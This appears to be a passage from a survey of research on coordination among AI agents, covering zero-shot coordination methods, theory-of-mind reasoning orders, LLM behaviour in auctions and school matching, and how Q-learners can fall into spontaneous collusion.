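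The agents also gained unequally, which the averages don't show. Under contracting, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.138, and Claude scored only 0.557, though with a wide margin of error. Gemini could score above 1, the result of universal cooperation, because contracts move points between agents. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. A designer responsible for every agent's results would need to look at these transfers as well as the total.

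When the researchers simulated a population in which better-performing models gradually replaced worse ones, the averages rose to 0.992 for repetition, 1.000 for mediation and 0.999 for contracting. Without a mechanism, the average fell to 0.021. Mechanisms that work only moderately well in a mixed population may therefore work much better once owners switch to more successful models. The researchers could not run this simulation for reputation.

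The guarantees discussed earlier work only if agent 2 can rely on agent 1 to avoid dominated strategies. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was its dominant strategy but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". A partner would have been wrong to rely on its rationality in those cases.

It is also unclear how much, if at all, the models reasoned about each other. The researchers gave the games and actions neutral labels, but in a sample response Gemini still identified one game as a classic Prisoner's Dilemma. A model that recognises a game can recall the standard answer without forming any beliefs about its partner. Comparing the two guarantees for three agents would be a cleaner experiment, especially with unfamiliar payoffs. The guarantees differ only in whether agent 2 is protected if agent 1 stays away, and therefore in whether agent 3 needs second-order certainty. If agent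 3 joined less often with the narrower guarantee, the extra order of belief would be a likely reason.

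## Building agents that reason about each other to a fixed depth

Designers often cannot change the rules. A carmaker, for example, does not decide what happens when its self-driving car meets another company's car in a narrow street. But it decides how its own car interprets other cars' behavior, and it may be able to agree with other carmakers on a general approach.

Researchers study this problem as zero-shot coordination. Separate teams train agents for the same cooperative game, and the agents then play together for the first time. The teams may agree on a training method, but not on how to play any particular game. Cross-play tests pair agents with partners they did not train with.

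### Removing arbitrary choices

Cooperative agents usually learn through self-play, in which copies of one agent practise together. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple game to show how this can go wrong. Two strangers each pick one of ten levers and score only if they pick the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the 1-point levers and score 1 with their training partner. But nothing distinguishes these nine levers from one another, so separately trained agents agree only one time in nine and average 0.11. They would do better to pick the 0.9 lever, the only one that stands out.

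Other-play finds this solution by training each agent with a partner whose labels have been shuffled. It chooses the policy π that maximises

E[ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ],

where J is the expected score, π¹ and π² are the two agents' parts of the policy, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. Shuffling the 1-point levers ruins any agreement to use a particular one, but it does not affect the 0.9 lever.

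The researchers also tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a limited hint, and the team can score up to 25 points. A leading self-play method averaged 23.97 with its training partner and 2.52 in cross-play. Other-play, which shuffled the colours of the cards, raised the cross-play score to 15.32. With an extra training task about which cards are playable, the cross-play score was 17.65 without other-play and 22.07 with it. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 with the best other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

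Other-play needs a list of the game's symmetries, and it removes only the conventions that depend on them. An agent could still use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) illustrates these limits with a game of two levers and two rounds. The agents choose at random in the first round. If their choices match, they can both repeat their choice or both switch, and other-play rates these plans equally. But an agent that repeats will fail to coordinate with a partner that switches.

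### Off-belief learning

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method that needs no list of symmetries. It separates what an agent assumes about past actions from what it assumes about future ones.

1. Fix a starting policy, π₀, which usually acts at random.
2. For each situation an agent might face, work out what it should believe about anything it cannot see, as if everyone had followed π₀ so far.
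3. Given that belief, find the action with the highest expected score if everyone follows the new policy, π₁, from then on.
4. To add a level of reasoning, put π₁ in place of π₀ and repeat.

In symbols, the value of action a after history h is

Q(a | h) = E[ r + V₁ | h, π₀ ],

where r is the immediate reward and V₁ is the expected later score if everyone follows π₁. The new policy picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/T). When T is close to zero, it almost always picks the best action.

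A small game shows the effect. Alice sees a cat or a dog, each equally likely, behind a wall that blocks Bob's view. She can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, remove the wall and lose 5 points, or end the game and earn 1 point. If she doesn't end the game, Bob can guess the animal, which earns 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or stop and earn 0.5. They share one score.

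Self-play agents learn to use the light and score 10. But some learn that "on" means cat and others that it means dog, so separately trained agents score 10 together about half the time and −10 otherwise. Under off-belief learning, Bob interprets the light as if Alice had set it at random. He therefore learns nothing about the animal from it, and since a guess would be worth 0 on average, he stops and gets 0.5. If Alice removes the wall, he can see the animal and guesses correctly. Alice anticipates both responses. She expects 0.5 from using the light, 1 from ending the game, and 10 − 5 = 5 from removing the wall, so she removes the wall.

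The usual method of building levels, where each level responds to the one below, does not find this solution. A level-1 Alice expects Bob to choose at random among his three options even when he can see the animal. She therefore values removing the wall at −5 + 0.5/3, or about −4.83, and ends the game for 1 point instead. Agents at higher levels go straight to using an arbitrary code for the light.

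The game still fails Börgers and Li's test, because Alice should use the light if she expects Bob to understand it. Off-belief learning instead fixes Bob's interpretation in advance, which helps only if both designers use the method.

Hu and colleagues prove that, for a given π₀ and T, the method has exactly one solution in games where agents take turns. The policy of the last agent to act depends only on the payoffs and the beliefs that π₀ implies, so it is fixed. This fixes the policy of the agent before it, and so on back to the start. Separate teams that use the same π₀ and T and solve the problem exactly will therefore get identical policies, and their agents will score as well together as copies of one agent would. In self-play, by contrast, beliefs depend on the policy that the agents are still learning, so training can converge to many different policies.

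The Hanabi results came close to this ideal. The last column shows scores with an agent that imitates human players.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | With human imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier self-play method | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
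| Off-belief learning, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

A level-1 agent scores nearly 21 points while inferring only the facts that its partner's choices reveal. A level-2 agent assumes that its partner tends to share useful facts and take good actions, as a level-1 agent would. Moving to level 2 adds 2.39 points in cross-play, while the third and fourth levels add only 0.44 and 0.08. More depth can also lower scores. With one partner trained by other-play, the average score rose from 10.83 at level 1 to 15.99 at level 2, then fell to 14.46 at level 4.

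### When agents move at the same time

The proof of a unique solution does not cover simultaneous moves. Hu and colleagues suggest having the agents move in an artificial order, though the second agent still cannot see what the first did. The second agent assumes that the first followed π₀, which restores uniqueness but does not guarantee a good result.

Suppose two agents each choose between two options and score 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. If π₀ is random, both options give the second agent the same expected score, so it picks each half the time. The first agent then has no reason to prefer either option. The solution is unique, but the agents match only half the time.

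The method assumes a shared reward, but its steps also apply to the Stag Hunt, where a joint stag hunt pays each agent 1, a lone stag hunter gets −1.2 and a hare hunter gets 0. If the second agent assumes that the first chose at random, hunting stag is worth 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 to it. It therefore hunts hare, and the first agent anticipates this and does the same. If π₀ instead hunts stag 60 percent of the time, stag is worth 0.6 − 0.48 = 0.12, and both hunt stag. The outcome depends on π₀, so the designers have to agree on it as well as on the method.

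### Language models in the same game

Specialised training has improved a little since then. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) revived the ordinary hierarchy by training all its levels at the same time. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 method by Forkel and colleagues scores more than 24 points in Hanabi. The strongest language models average only about 15, even when software makes deductions for them and the scoring rule is more generous.

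Hayler and colleagues also gave language models the cat-and-dog game and told them to play well with unfamiliar partners. Each model chose its actions from a written description. Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, recognised that any code for the light was arbitrary but still decided that "on" naturally meant cat, while GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that it naturally meant dog.

Copies of one model did not reliably agree either. Removing the wall guarantees 5 points, but pairs of GPT-5.2 agents averaged 4.50 and pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast agents averaged −0.75. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75 percent of the time, but only about 5 percent when the researchers told it that its partner was a copy. It apparently expected a copy to share its code, although the models had no consistent code.

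More capable models did not reliably do better. The small models Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B usually removed the wall, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking consistently turned on the light, whichever animal it saw. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than GPT-5.2.

The researchers then added a short set of principles, which they call a coordination-friendly definition, to the prompt. Under these principles, agents should avoid any signal that an equivalent signal could replace and any division of roles that they could equally well reverse. With this addition, both GPT-5.2 and Grok scored exactly 5 in every game. An automated search produced a shorter version, under which agents should prefer actions that would be reasonable under several plausible interpretations by their partner. This principle resembles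 Börgers and Li's test, which requires a choice that is best under every compatible forecast, but this principle is looser and applies to the agent instead of the rules.

Avoiding conventions lowers scores when agents have time to develop them. In a ten-round version of the game, revealing the answer every time earns 50 points. Without the first set of principles, pairs of Grok agents averaged 95.80 and pairs of GPT-5.2 agents 82.71. With it, both averaged 50. Hayler and colleagues expect off-belief learning to have the same weakness, because it ignores any meaning a signal acquires during play. They still prefer too little coordination to confident reliance on a code the partner may not share.

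### Agents with assigned reasoning orders

Off-belief learning limits how agents interpret past actions. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) instead set how many steps of reasoning an agent does about its partner's next action. Their ToM-0, ToM-1 and ToM-2 agents use the theory-of-mind orders described earlier, in which an agent above order 0 responds to a partner one order below. All the agents used the language model LLaMA-3.3-70B, and the researchers ran each setting 30 times.

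In the simplest task, two agents choose between A and B for 15 rounds. Each gets 5 points if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same, so the maximum is 75. In one version, agents see only their partner's previous choice. Every game starts as if the agents had just chosen the same option, because agents that choose differently by luck tend to continue doing so. The scores therefore measure how well agents recover from a failure to coordinate.

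Suppose both agents have just chosen A. A ToM-0 agent responds to its partner's A by switching to B. A ToM-1 agent expects this switch, so it stays with A. A ToM-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches. Two ToM-0 agents keep switching together and two ToM-1 agents keep waiting for each other to switch, so both pairs score 0. A ToM-0 agent and a ToM-1 agent coordinate immediately and score 75.

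The researchers also tested a version in which agents see how often their partner has chosen each option, as well as three tasks with movement. In two grid games, agents must reach their own targets without blocking each other, and in the second game one agent has to step away from its target to let the other pass. In the third task, an adapted version of the video game Overcooked, agents cook and deliver onion soup in a symmetrical kitchen. The grid games end after 30 steps and Overcooked after 100, and a failure is counted as taking the full time. Where the table gives two figures, the lower-order agent was player 1 in the first and player 2 in the second.

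| Orders | Points, last choice visible | Points, counts visible | Steps, grid game 1 | Steps, grid game 2 | Steps, Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 11.67 | 30.00 | 30.00 | 100.00 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 23.37 | 30.00 | 96.40 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 12.33 | 29.67 | 30.00 | 83.50 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 / 0 | 16.00 / 22.00 | 28.17 / 30.00 | 30.00 / 29.93 | 94.97 / 99.13 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 / 75 | 75 / 75 | 6.00 / 6.03 | 8.13 / 7.07 | 44.17 / 43.83 |
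| 1 and 2 | 75 / 75 | 75 / 75 | 6.10 / 5.93 | 7.10 / 7.93 | 48.90 / 51.00 |

Pairs of agents did far better in every task when their orders differed by one. Mu and colleagues call such orders aligned and conclude that agents need them.

### Adapting to a partner's order

An agent usually doesn't know its partner's order, so Mu and colleagues built an adaptive agent that estimates the order. In each round, the agent predicts what a partner of order 0, 1 or 2 would do, chooses one prediction to respond to, and then compares all three with what its partner did.

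Follow-the-Leader and Hedge are two ways for an agent to choose which order of reasoning to use. Follow-the-Leader uses the order with the fewest wrong predictions so far. Hedge gives each order a weight, multiplies that weight by about 0.37 each time the order makes a wrong prediction, and picks an order at random in proportion to the weights. With fixed-order partners in the A-or-B game, Follow-the-Leader scored 70 or 75 and Hedge averaged between 70 and about 73.

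Follow-the-Leader and Hedge differed when two adaptive agents were paired. Two Follow-the-Leader agents scored 0, while two Hedge agents averaged 68.17 when they saw only the last choice and 64.33 when they saw the counts. Follow-the-Leader has no deliberate randomness, so two copies that start in the same position keep making the same choice. If both assume a ToM-0 partner, both stay. Each then concludes that its partner is a ToM-1 agent, so both switch. Two Hedge agents eventually make different choices because Hedge chooses randomly.

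Follow-the-Leader pairs also did badly in the grid games, averaging 20.90 and 27.23 steps, compared with 7.60 and 8.57 for Hedge pairs. In Overcooked, however, both kinds of pairs took about 51 steps, so the problem depends on the task.

In the A-or-B game, an agent that repeats its choice after a success and tosses a coin after a failure does about as well as the adaptive agents. With a copy of itself or a partner of any fixed order, each toss succeeds half the time, so the agent loses about one round on average and has an expected score of 70. Modeling their partners therefore gained the adaptive agents at most 5 points over this simpler rule.

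Estimating the partner's order may be more useful in richer tasks, but the evidence is modest. Across a mix of partners in Overcooked, the adaptive agents averaged 48.05 steps with Follow-the-Leader and 49.16 with Hedge, while the best fixed-order agent averaged 55.97. But a conventional reinforcement learner trained with a population of partners averaged 49.09.

Alignment mattered less when Mu and colleagues added a third option, C, and made the model's answers more random. Agents still had to choose differently, but two of the three options worked against any choice by the partner. When agents saw only the last choice, pairs with orders 0 and 1 averaged about 74 points, and two ToM-1 agents averaged 54.33. But pairs with orders 1 and 2 averaged only 46.50 or 61.00, depending on which agent was player 1. Two agents choosing at random would average 50. The researchers changed the number of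 options and the randomness together, so it is unclear which change weakened the effect.

### Why the same depth for everyone is not enough

Mu and colleagues do not discuss mechanism design, but their results imply that giving every agent only first-order reasoning does not ensure coordination. Two such agents (ToM-1) scored 0 in the A-or-B game and never completed the second grid game.

The agents in successful pairs have unequal roles. In the A-or-B game, one switches and the other stays. A ToM-2 agent that sees only the last choice acts just like a ToM-0 agent, so its greater depth only determines which role it takes. A delegation mechanism also has unequal roles, since only the delegate needs a forecast, but its rules assign them. If separate owners build the agents, nobody may be able to make one ToM-0 and the other ToM-1, and the owners could cause coordination to fail by all following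 the same advice.

This is consistent with Börgers and Li. The A-or-B game fails their test for the same reason the Stag Hunt does, and knowing the partner's objective would not show whether a ToM-1 agent is right about how its partner reasons.

Hayler and colleagues describe a similar failure in which two Waymo cars met at a narrow passage and each tried to yield to the other. In one of their games, two agents must cross a fragile bridge one at a time. Their first set of principles discourages reversible roles, which the agents need in this game. With these principles, pairs of Grok agents failed 30 percent of the time, up from 14 percent, because each agent waited for the other to go first. The pairs' average score still improved, from about −150 to −16, because the bridge no longer collapsed.

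But identical agents do not always get stuck. In a game based on the Waymo incident, pairs of Grok agents never failed and pairs of GPT-5.2 agents failed 2 percent of the time, even though no agent was assigned a reasoning order. Random variation in their answers may have been enough to separate them, as it was for Hedge. Designers who want more certainty could add a rule based on a public difference between the agents, such as letting the car travelling uphill go first. Every agent would then have to know the rule and expect the others to follow it.

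### Acting on a correct prediction

An accurate model of a partner helps only if the agent acts on it. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, studied this problem in kitchen games based on Overcooked. Their agent, BayesBeliefAgent, estimates which task its partner is doing, such as washing or chopping. It multiplies the prior probability of each task by the probability of the partner's recent movements given that task, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

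For example, suppose washing and chopping start out equally likely, and the partner takes three steps that each have probability 0.6 if it is going to wash and 0.2 if it is going to chop. The probability of washing rises to 0.216/(0.216 + 0.008), about 96 percent. If the partner then does something unlikely for an agent that is washing, BayesBeliefAgent can interrupt its task and ask a language model for a new plan. It does this only if its estimate was stable and confident, so that odd movements don't cause constant replanning.

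The researchers compared BayesBeliefAgent with ProAgent, an earlier language-model agent that does not revise its beliefs in this way. In an open kitchen, BayesBeliefAgent identified its partner's task correctly 79 percent of the time and ProAgent 78 percent. But even when ProAgent was right about its partner, it chose or continued an unsuitable task 41 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for BayesBeliefAgent. The difference was smaller in a layout where neither agent could finish the work alone, with 47 percent for ProAgent and 42 percent for BayesBeliefAgent.

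Another comparison tested the effects of including the estimate in the agent's prompt and using it to interrupt the agent's plans, separately and together. With one group of partners in the open kitchen, an agent that did neither averaged 1,080 points. Adding the estimate to the prompt raised the average to 1,190, using it only for interruptions raised it to 1,405, and doing both raised it to 1,533. The agent that did both replanned about twice per game, while one that replanned every ten steps did so 43 times for a similar score of 1,490.

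The results varied widely between games, and some comparisons with other partners gave the opposite result. Agents trained by reinforcement learning also beat BayesBeliefAgent in most settings. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for instance, the best of them averaged 1,237 points with one group of partners, compared with 506 for BayesBeliefAgent.

Simply asking a model to think about its partners is less reliable. In *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Kostka and Chudziak (2026) had three agents deliver food, medicine and security to city districts, and sometimes told them to predict what the others would do. The more advanced models sometimes coordinated better when told to do this, but less capable ones often predicted wrongly and got in each other's way. The models were all from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

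## Whether learned agents avoid dominated strategies

In a strategically simple mechanism, each agent is certain that the others avoid weakly dominated strategies. Testing cannot justify that certainty about trained agents, but many mechanisms still work if the other agents occasionally make mistakes.

The error rate that agents can tolerate in one another depends on the payoffs. Suppose a guarantee makes hunting stag the dominant strategy for agent 1 in the Stag Hunt. Agent 2 should still hunt stag as long as agent 1 errs less than 5/11 of the time, or about 45 percent. If there are three agents, and agents 1 and 2 have full guarantees and err independently, agent 3 should hunt stag as long as each of them errs less than about 26 percent of the time.

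The margin can be much smaller. In the first voting table discussed earlier, an agent 1 that ranks c first, a second and b last can vote for c or take the default, a. If it values a at 0.4 and considers all six rankings of agent 2 equally likely, voting for c is worth 0.467. Agents that rank c first and a last should never vote for b, but if more than 40 percent of them do so by mistake, the default becomes the better choice for agent 1. If a is worth 0.49 to agent 1, that threshold falls to 4 percent.

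### Language models in auctions and school admissions

*Engineering Simplicity* measured such mistakes in two mechanisms with dominant strategies. Its main tests used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. The researchers chose models that could follow the tasks but still made errors, so the results do not describe the best current systems.

In the first task, three bidders with private values between $0 and $49 took part in a sealed-bid second-price auction, where bidding one's value is dominant. In the second, four students ranked four schools under deferred acceptance. Each student applies to its first choice, and each school provisionally keeps its highest-priority applicant. Rejected students then apply to their next choice, and this repeats until no one is rejected. Ranking the schools truthfully is dominant, because trying its favourite school first does not harm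 a student's chances at the next one.

The table shows how far the average bid was from the bidder's value in the sealed-bid auction and an equivalent ascending auction. The last column shows the share of school pairs that the models ranked in the wrong order.

| Model | Sealed bids | Ascending auction | Matching errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 | 5.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 | 7.6% |
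| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 | 1.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 | 2.6% |

The average matching error was 4.2 percent. A ranking of four schools contains six pairs, so this is one reversed pair for every four rankings, and at least three quarters of the rankings were fully truthful. GPT-4o made the fewest matching errors but had the second-largest average deviation in the sealed-bid auction, so a model's record in one mechanism is a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

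Most of the auction errors followed a pattern in which the models planned to bid slightly below their value to keep a profit margin. This makes sense in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, but GPT-4o stated such a plan about as often in second-price auctions (68 percent) as in first-price auctions (66 percent). A rival that accounted for this could predict GPT-4o's bids better than one that assumed GPT-4o was rational. But the rival would have to learn the pattern from experience with GPT-4o, because GPT-4o's objective doesn't imply it.

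These mistakes also cost little. Suppose a bidder with a value of $40 bids $37 against two truthful rivals whose values are spread evenly between $0 and $49. The lower bid changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between $37 and $40, which happens about 10 percent of the time. The bidder loses $0.14 on average, out of an expected gain of $8.89. An agent that learns from its own results would therefore get little evidence that underbidding is a mistake.

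The ascending auction reduced the average deviation across the four models from −$2.67 to about −$0.50. Bidders only had to decide whether to stay in as the price rose, and none stayed in much beyond its value. The buyer in the price-cap sale makes a similar choice when it accepts or rejects a price, so this result is encouraging for that mechanism, although the study did not test it.

The models also took part in a step-by-step version of the matching procedure, which mostly asks students whether a particular school is their favourite among those remaining. Claude answered wrongly in 8.2 percent of 194 decisions and Gemma in 1.4 percent of 210, while Gemini and GPT-4o made no errors. These figures count single decisions, whereas the earlier ones count pairs in complete rankings, so comparing them does not show whether the step-by-step version reduced errors.

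In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) found that language models reported their preferences truthfully much more often than human subjects in comparable experiments. This was true under deferred acceptance and under a modified version that gives students better places overall but is not strategy-proof. Top trading cycles, which is strategy-proof, did not always produce more truthful reports than the modified version.

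The models may therefore be truthful out of habit rather than because they recognise a dominant strategy. This habit helps when agents report their preferences and truthful reports are dominant. It helps less in the vote that treats both voters alike, because honesty alone does not determine whether a voter should vote strongly or weakly.

### Asking for beliefs that are not needed

*Engineering Simplicity* also tested whether extra text could improve decisions without changing the rules. Some prompts explained the possible outcomes or why truthfulness was safe, and others asked the models to think about their rivals. The table gives averages across the four models. The third column counts overbids and underbids alike, so they cannot cancel out.

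| Added text | Average deviation of bids | Average size of deviation | Matching errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$2.67 | $3.16 to $3.20 | 4.2% |
| Possible outcomes set out | −$1.13 | $1.29 | 1.7% |
| Why truthfulness is safe | −$1.53 | $1.95 | 0.2% |
| First-order beliefs | −$3.04 | $3.93 | 5.1% |
| Second-order beliefs | −$3.47 | $3.87 | 9.1% |

The baseline in the third column varies slightly because the researchers compared different prompts with different control groups.

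Both belief prompts made the average results worse, although beliefs are irrelevant when truthfulness is a dominant strategy. Gemma's results worsened most, with matching errors rising from 2.6 to 14.3 percent when the prompt asked for second-order beliefs. Gemini was a partial exception, since its matching improved slightly with both prompts and its average bid barely changed. But overbids and underbids cancel out in that average, and the first-order prompt still increased the absolute gap between Gemini's bids and its value.

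The evidence for each effect is weaker than the averages suggest. The first-order prompt's effect on the size of bidding errors remained statistically significant after correction for testing twenty prompts, but the second-order prompt's did not. The first-order effect also lost significance in a more conservative test that treated each model as a single observation.

A third prompt told the bidders that everyone was rational, that everyone knew this, and so on without end. It reduced the average bidding error from $3.16 to $2.13, though this result also failed the more conservative test. Common knowledge includes every order of belief, so the reduction does not fit a simple rule that higher orders do more damage.

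The wording may explain the difference, because the prompts differed in the advice they implied as well as in the order of belief. The first-order prompt included a question about what the other players would do, followed by "Does this affect what you should do?", which could suggest to a model that the answer is yes. The question in the common-knowledge prompt was whether there was a strategy that all rational bidders would converge on, which hints that a good strategy exists.

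The first-order prompt also elicited a forecast of the others' actions, not a belief about their objectives. An agent needs neither kind of belief in either mechanism, so the experiment shows only that unnecessary reasoning can distract a model. *Engineering Simplicity* notes that thinking about opponents may become useful in tasks without dominant strategies.

Researchers could test this by giving a model the role of the seller in the earlier price-cap sale, where the best price is known and errors would be easy to measure. They could compare a prompt about what the buyer is likely to want with one about what the buyer expects the seller to do. If strategic simplicity helps language models as intended, the first prompt should improve prices and the second should be unnecessary.

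Instructions from an agent's owner can also cause dominated play. When models were told to be averse to risk, their average bidding error rose from $3.20 to $4.71, and their matching errors rose from 4.2 percent to about 19 percent. A bidder's attitude to risk should make no difference in these auctions, because bidding what the item is worth to it is best whatever the others do. An owner who tells an agent to be careful may therefore make its behaviour less rational.

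An agent's explanation does not reliably show whether it will avoid dominated strategies. Models bid better after reading a text about why truthful bids are safe, but none of the 600 plans they wrote after reading it repeated the reason. When another prompt asked models to consider the worst case for each bid, the share of plans that mentioned it rose from 2 to 43 percent, but the bids did not detectably improve. However, when a plan named an amount, the model nearly always bid about that amount, so the choice an agent announces is a better guide to its behavior than the reasons it gives.

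### Acting on beliefs

An agent in a strategically simple mechanism may still need to form a first-order belief and calculate its best response. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studies both steps in games where beliefs matter, using Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B.

In one set of games, a model repeatedly chose between two actions against an opponent that followed a fixed but hidden strategy. The model knew the payoffs and saw every previous choice. In the other games, it had to infer opponents' cards in a simplified form of poker or find the one player who did not know a secret word.

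The researchers compared what the models said about the hidden facts with what a simple statistical model could extract from their internal states. They call this extracted information "internal beliefs", without claiming that it amounts to belief in a philosophical sense. The internal beliefs were more accurate than the models' answers in four of five comparisons, but they overweighted the first and most recent events and, over long games, drifted away from the values implied by probability theory.

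The models also failed to make good use of these beliefs. According to Sobotka and colleagues, acting optimally on the internal beliefs would have raised payoffs in about 95 percent of games. Part of the problem was a bias toward particular action labels, such as A over B. Putting the internal beliefs into the prompt made the models' choices follow them more closely but did not consistently raise payoffs.

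Some of these errors may have been dominated choices. In a sample prompt, the model gets 4.2 or 4.4 points from action A, depending on the opponent's action, and 9.6 or 7.9 from action B. B is better whatever the opponent does, but the history lists A as the model's choice in at least two of the eight previous rounds. If the model made those choices itself, no belief about the opponent could justify them. Such cases would not be rare when payoffs are drawn independently at random, because a given player then has a dominant action in about half of all games with two actions each.

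The agents in Goel and colleagues' kitchen experiments had a similar problem: they often chose unsuitable tasks even when they were right about their partner. A mechanism that requires only first-order beliefs does not solve this problem, but it makes the remaining calculation well defined. A designer could therefore ask the agent for its belief and use ordinary software to calculate the best choice. This would help only if the agent reported its belief accurately, which is worth checking because the models' answers do not always match their internal states.

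### Whether newer models solve the problem

Stronger models make far fewer of these errors in standard auctions. *Engineering Simplicity* also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Given the usual description of the sealed-bid second-price auction, these models bid an average of $0.03 away from their values. Many of their plans included a formal argument that bidding one's value is dominant, which the older models hardly ever gave.

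But a different description of the same rules caused large errors in some models. In this version, a "price to win" equals the highest bid by anyone else, and a bidder who offers more wins and pays that price. This accurately describes a second-price auction. Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero, meaning exactly truthful bids, to $8.70, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from $0.12 to $2.24. The two versions of GPT-5 were unaffected.

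In 145 of its plans, most of which followed the new description, Claude went wrong by solving for a first-price auction. It correctly derived that auction's equilibrium, in which each of three bidders offers two thirds of its value, so a bidder with a value of $40 would offer $26.67. Against the two truthful rivals in the earlier example, this bid costs the bidder $2.30 on average, about a quarter of its expected gain and far more than the older models typically lost by underbidding.

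A rival that had tested Claude Sonnet 5 only with the usual description of the rules would have had good reason to trust it. Low average error is therefore not enough to justify trust, especially if many agents run on the same model and read the same rules, because they may all make the same mistake at once. A designer can test several accurate descriptions of the rules and keep one that works for every model likely to take part.

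The second-price auction is also a textbook example that a model may recognise, so strong performance there is weaker evidence that the model would do well in an unfamiliar mechanism. The two-voter mechanism would be a harder test, because most voters have a dominant strategy but have to find it in a table of 25 outcomes.

### How simple learners can favour a dominated action

Unlike language models, which read the rules, many reinforcement learners find out what to do only by trying actions and observing rewards. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) shows why two such agents can fail to discover a dominant action, even though that action is better whatever the other agent does.

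The agents in the study use Q-learning, in which each agent keeps an estimate of the value of each action. An agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with probability ε it picks one at random. After each round, it moves the estimate for the action it took slightly towards the reward it received and leaves its other estimates unchanged.

In the example, two agents each have $2 and can keep it or invest it in a common pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the agents share it equally. If g is 1.8, both get $3.60 when both invest and $2 when both keep their money. If only one invests, it gets $1.80 and the other gets $3.80. Each agent therefore gets $0.20 more by keeping its money, whatever the other does.

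Suppose ε is 0.1, so each agent takes its less favoured action 5 percent of the time. The average reward from each action depends on which action both agents currently favour. The figures below exclude future rewards.

| | Both favour investing | Both favour keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward from investing | $3.51 | $1.89 |
| Average reward from keeping | $3.71 | $2.09 |

While both agents favour investing, each occasionally tries keeping the money and earns well from it. One agent's estimate for keeping eventually exceeds its estimate for investing, so it switches. This makes investing much less profitable for the other, which soon switches too. Keeping now earns only about $2.09, and because both agents do it 95 percent of the time, their estimates for it fall quickly.

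The estimates for investing should also fall, to $1.89, but the agents now invest only 5 percent of the time, so these estimates stay near $3.51. Keeping soon looks worse than investing, so both agents go back to investing. They never learn that keeping is better, because they compare the reward from keeping when both keep with the reward from investing when both invest.

The agents explore independently, but their estimates rise and fall together because each agent's reward depends on what the other does. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. Neither agent remembers past play, so neither can punish or reward the other for it.

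To analyse the cycle, the paper approximates many small updates by a continuous process and assumes that both agents start with the same estimates. The cycle can then persist only if

ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g).

When g is 1.8, the right-hand side is 2/3. If ε is 0.1 and the starting estimates lead to the cycle, the paper's formula implies that the agents favour investing about 99 percent of the time. The simulations produce similar cycles even without assuming equal starting estimates.

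More exploration can break the cycle, but it is a poor solution. With ε at 2/3, an agent that has correctly learned to favour keeping its money would still invest one third of the time. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) reports a related effect in a pricing game. More exploration at first reduced collusion between Q-learners, but beyond some point prices rose again because the agents chose at random so often.

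The same thing can happen in a strategy-proof auction. Banchio and Mantegazza simulated two advertisers that used Q-learning to choose which of three keywords to bid on in second-price auctions. Whenever they bid, they bid their true value. Bidding on all three keywords was dominant, and both advertisers learned to do so in more than half of the 50 simulations. In 18, however, each learned to stay out of the auction for the other's main keyword. This doubled their expected payoffs from 0.3 to 0.6 per round, at the ad seller's expense.

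### Feedback on actions not taken

Coupling disappears if the agents also learn what their other actions would have earned. In the investment game, an agent that knows its partner's choice can calculate the rewards for both keeping and investing, then move each estimate the same fraction of the way towards its reward. Keeping earns $0.20 more than investing in every round, whatever the partner does, so the difference between the two estimates moves steadily towards $0.20.

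Banchio and Mantegazza prove a more general result for a family of learning methods that includes Q-learning. An agent that updates all its estimates at the same rate learns its dominant strategy, regardless of how the others learn. If the strategy is only weakly dominant, every combination of the others' actions must keep occurring with some minimum probability. Otherwise, the agent might never face a situation in which the dominant strategy does better.

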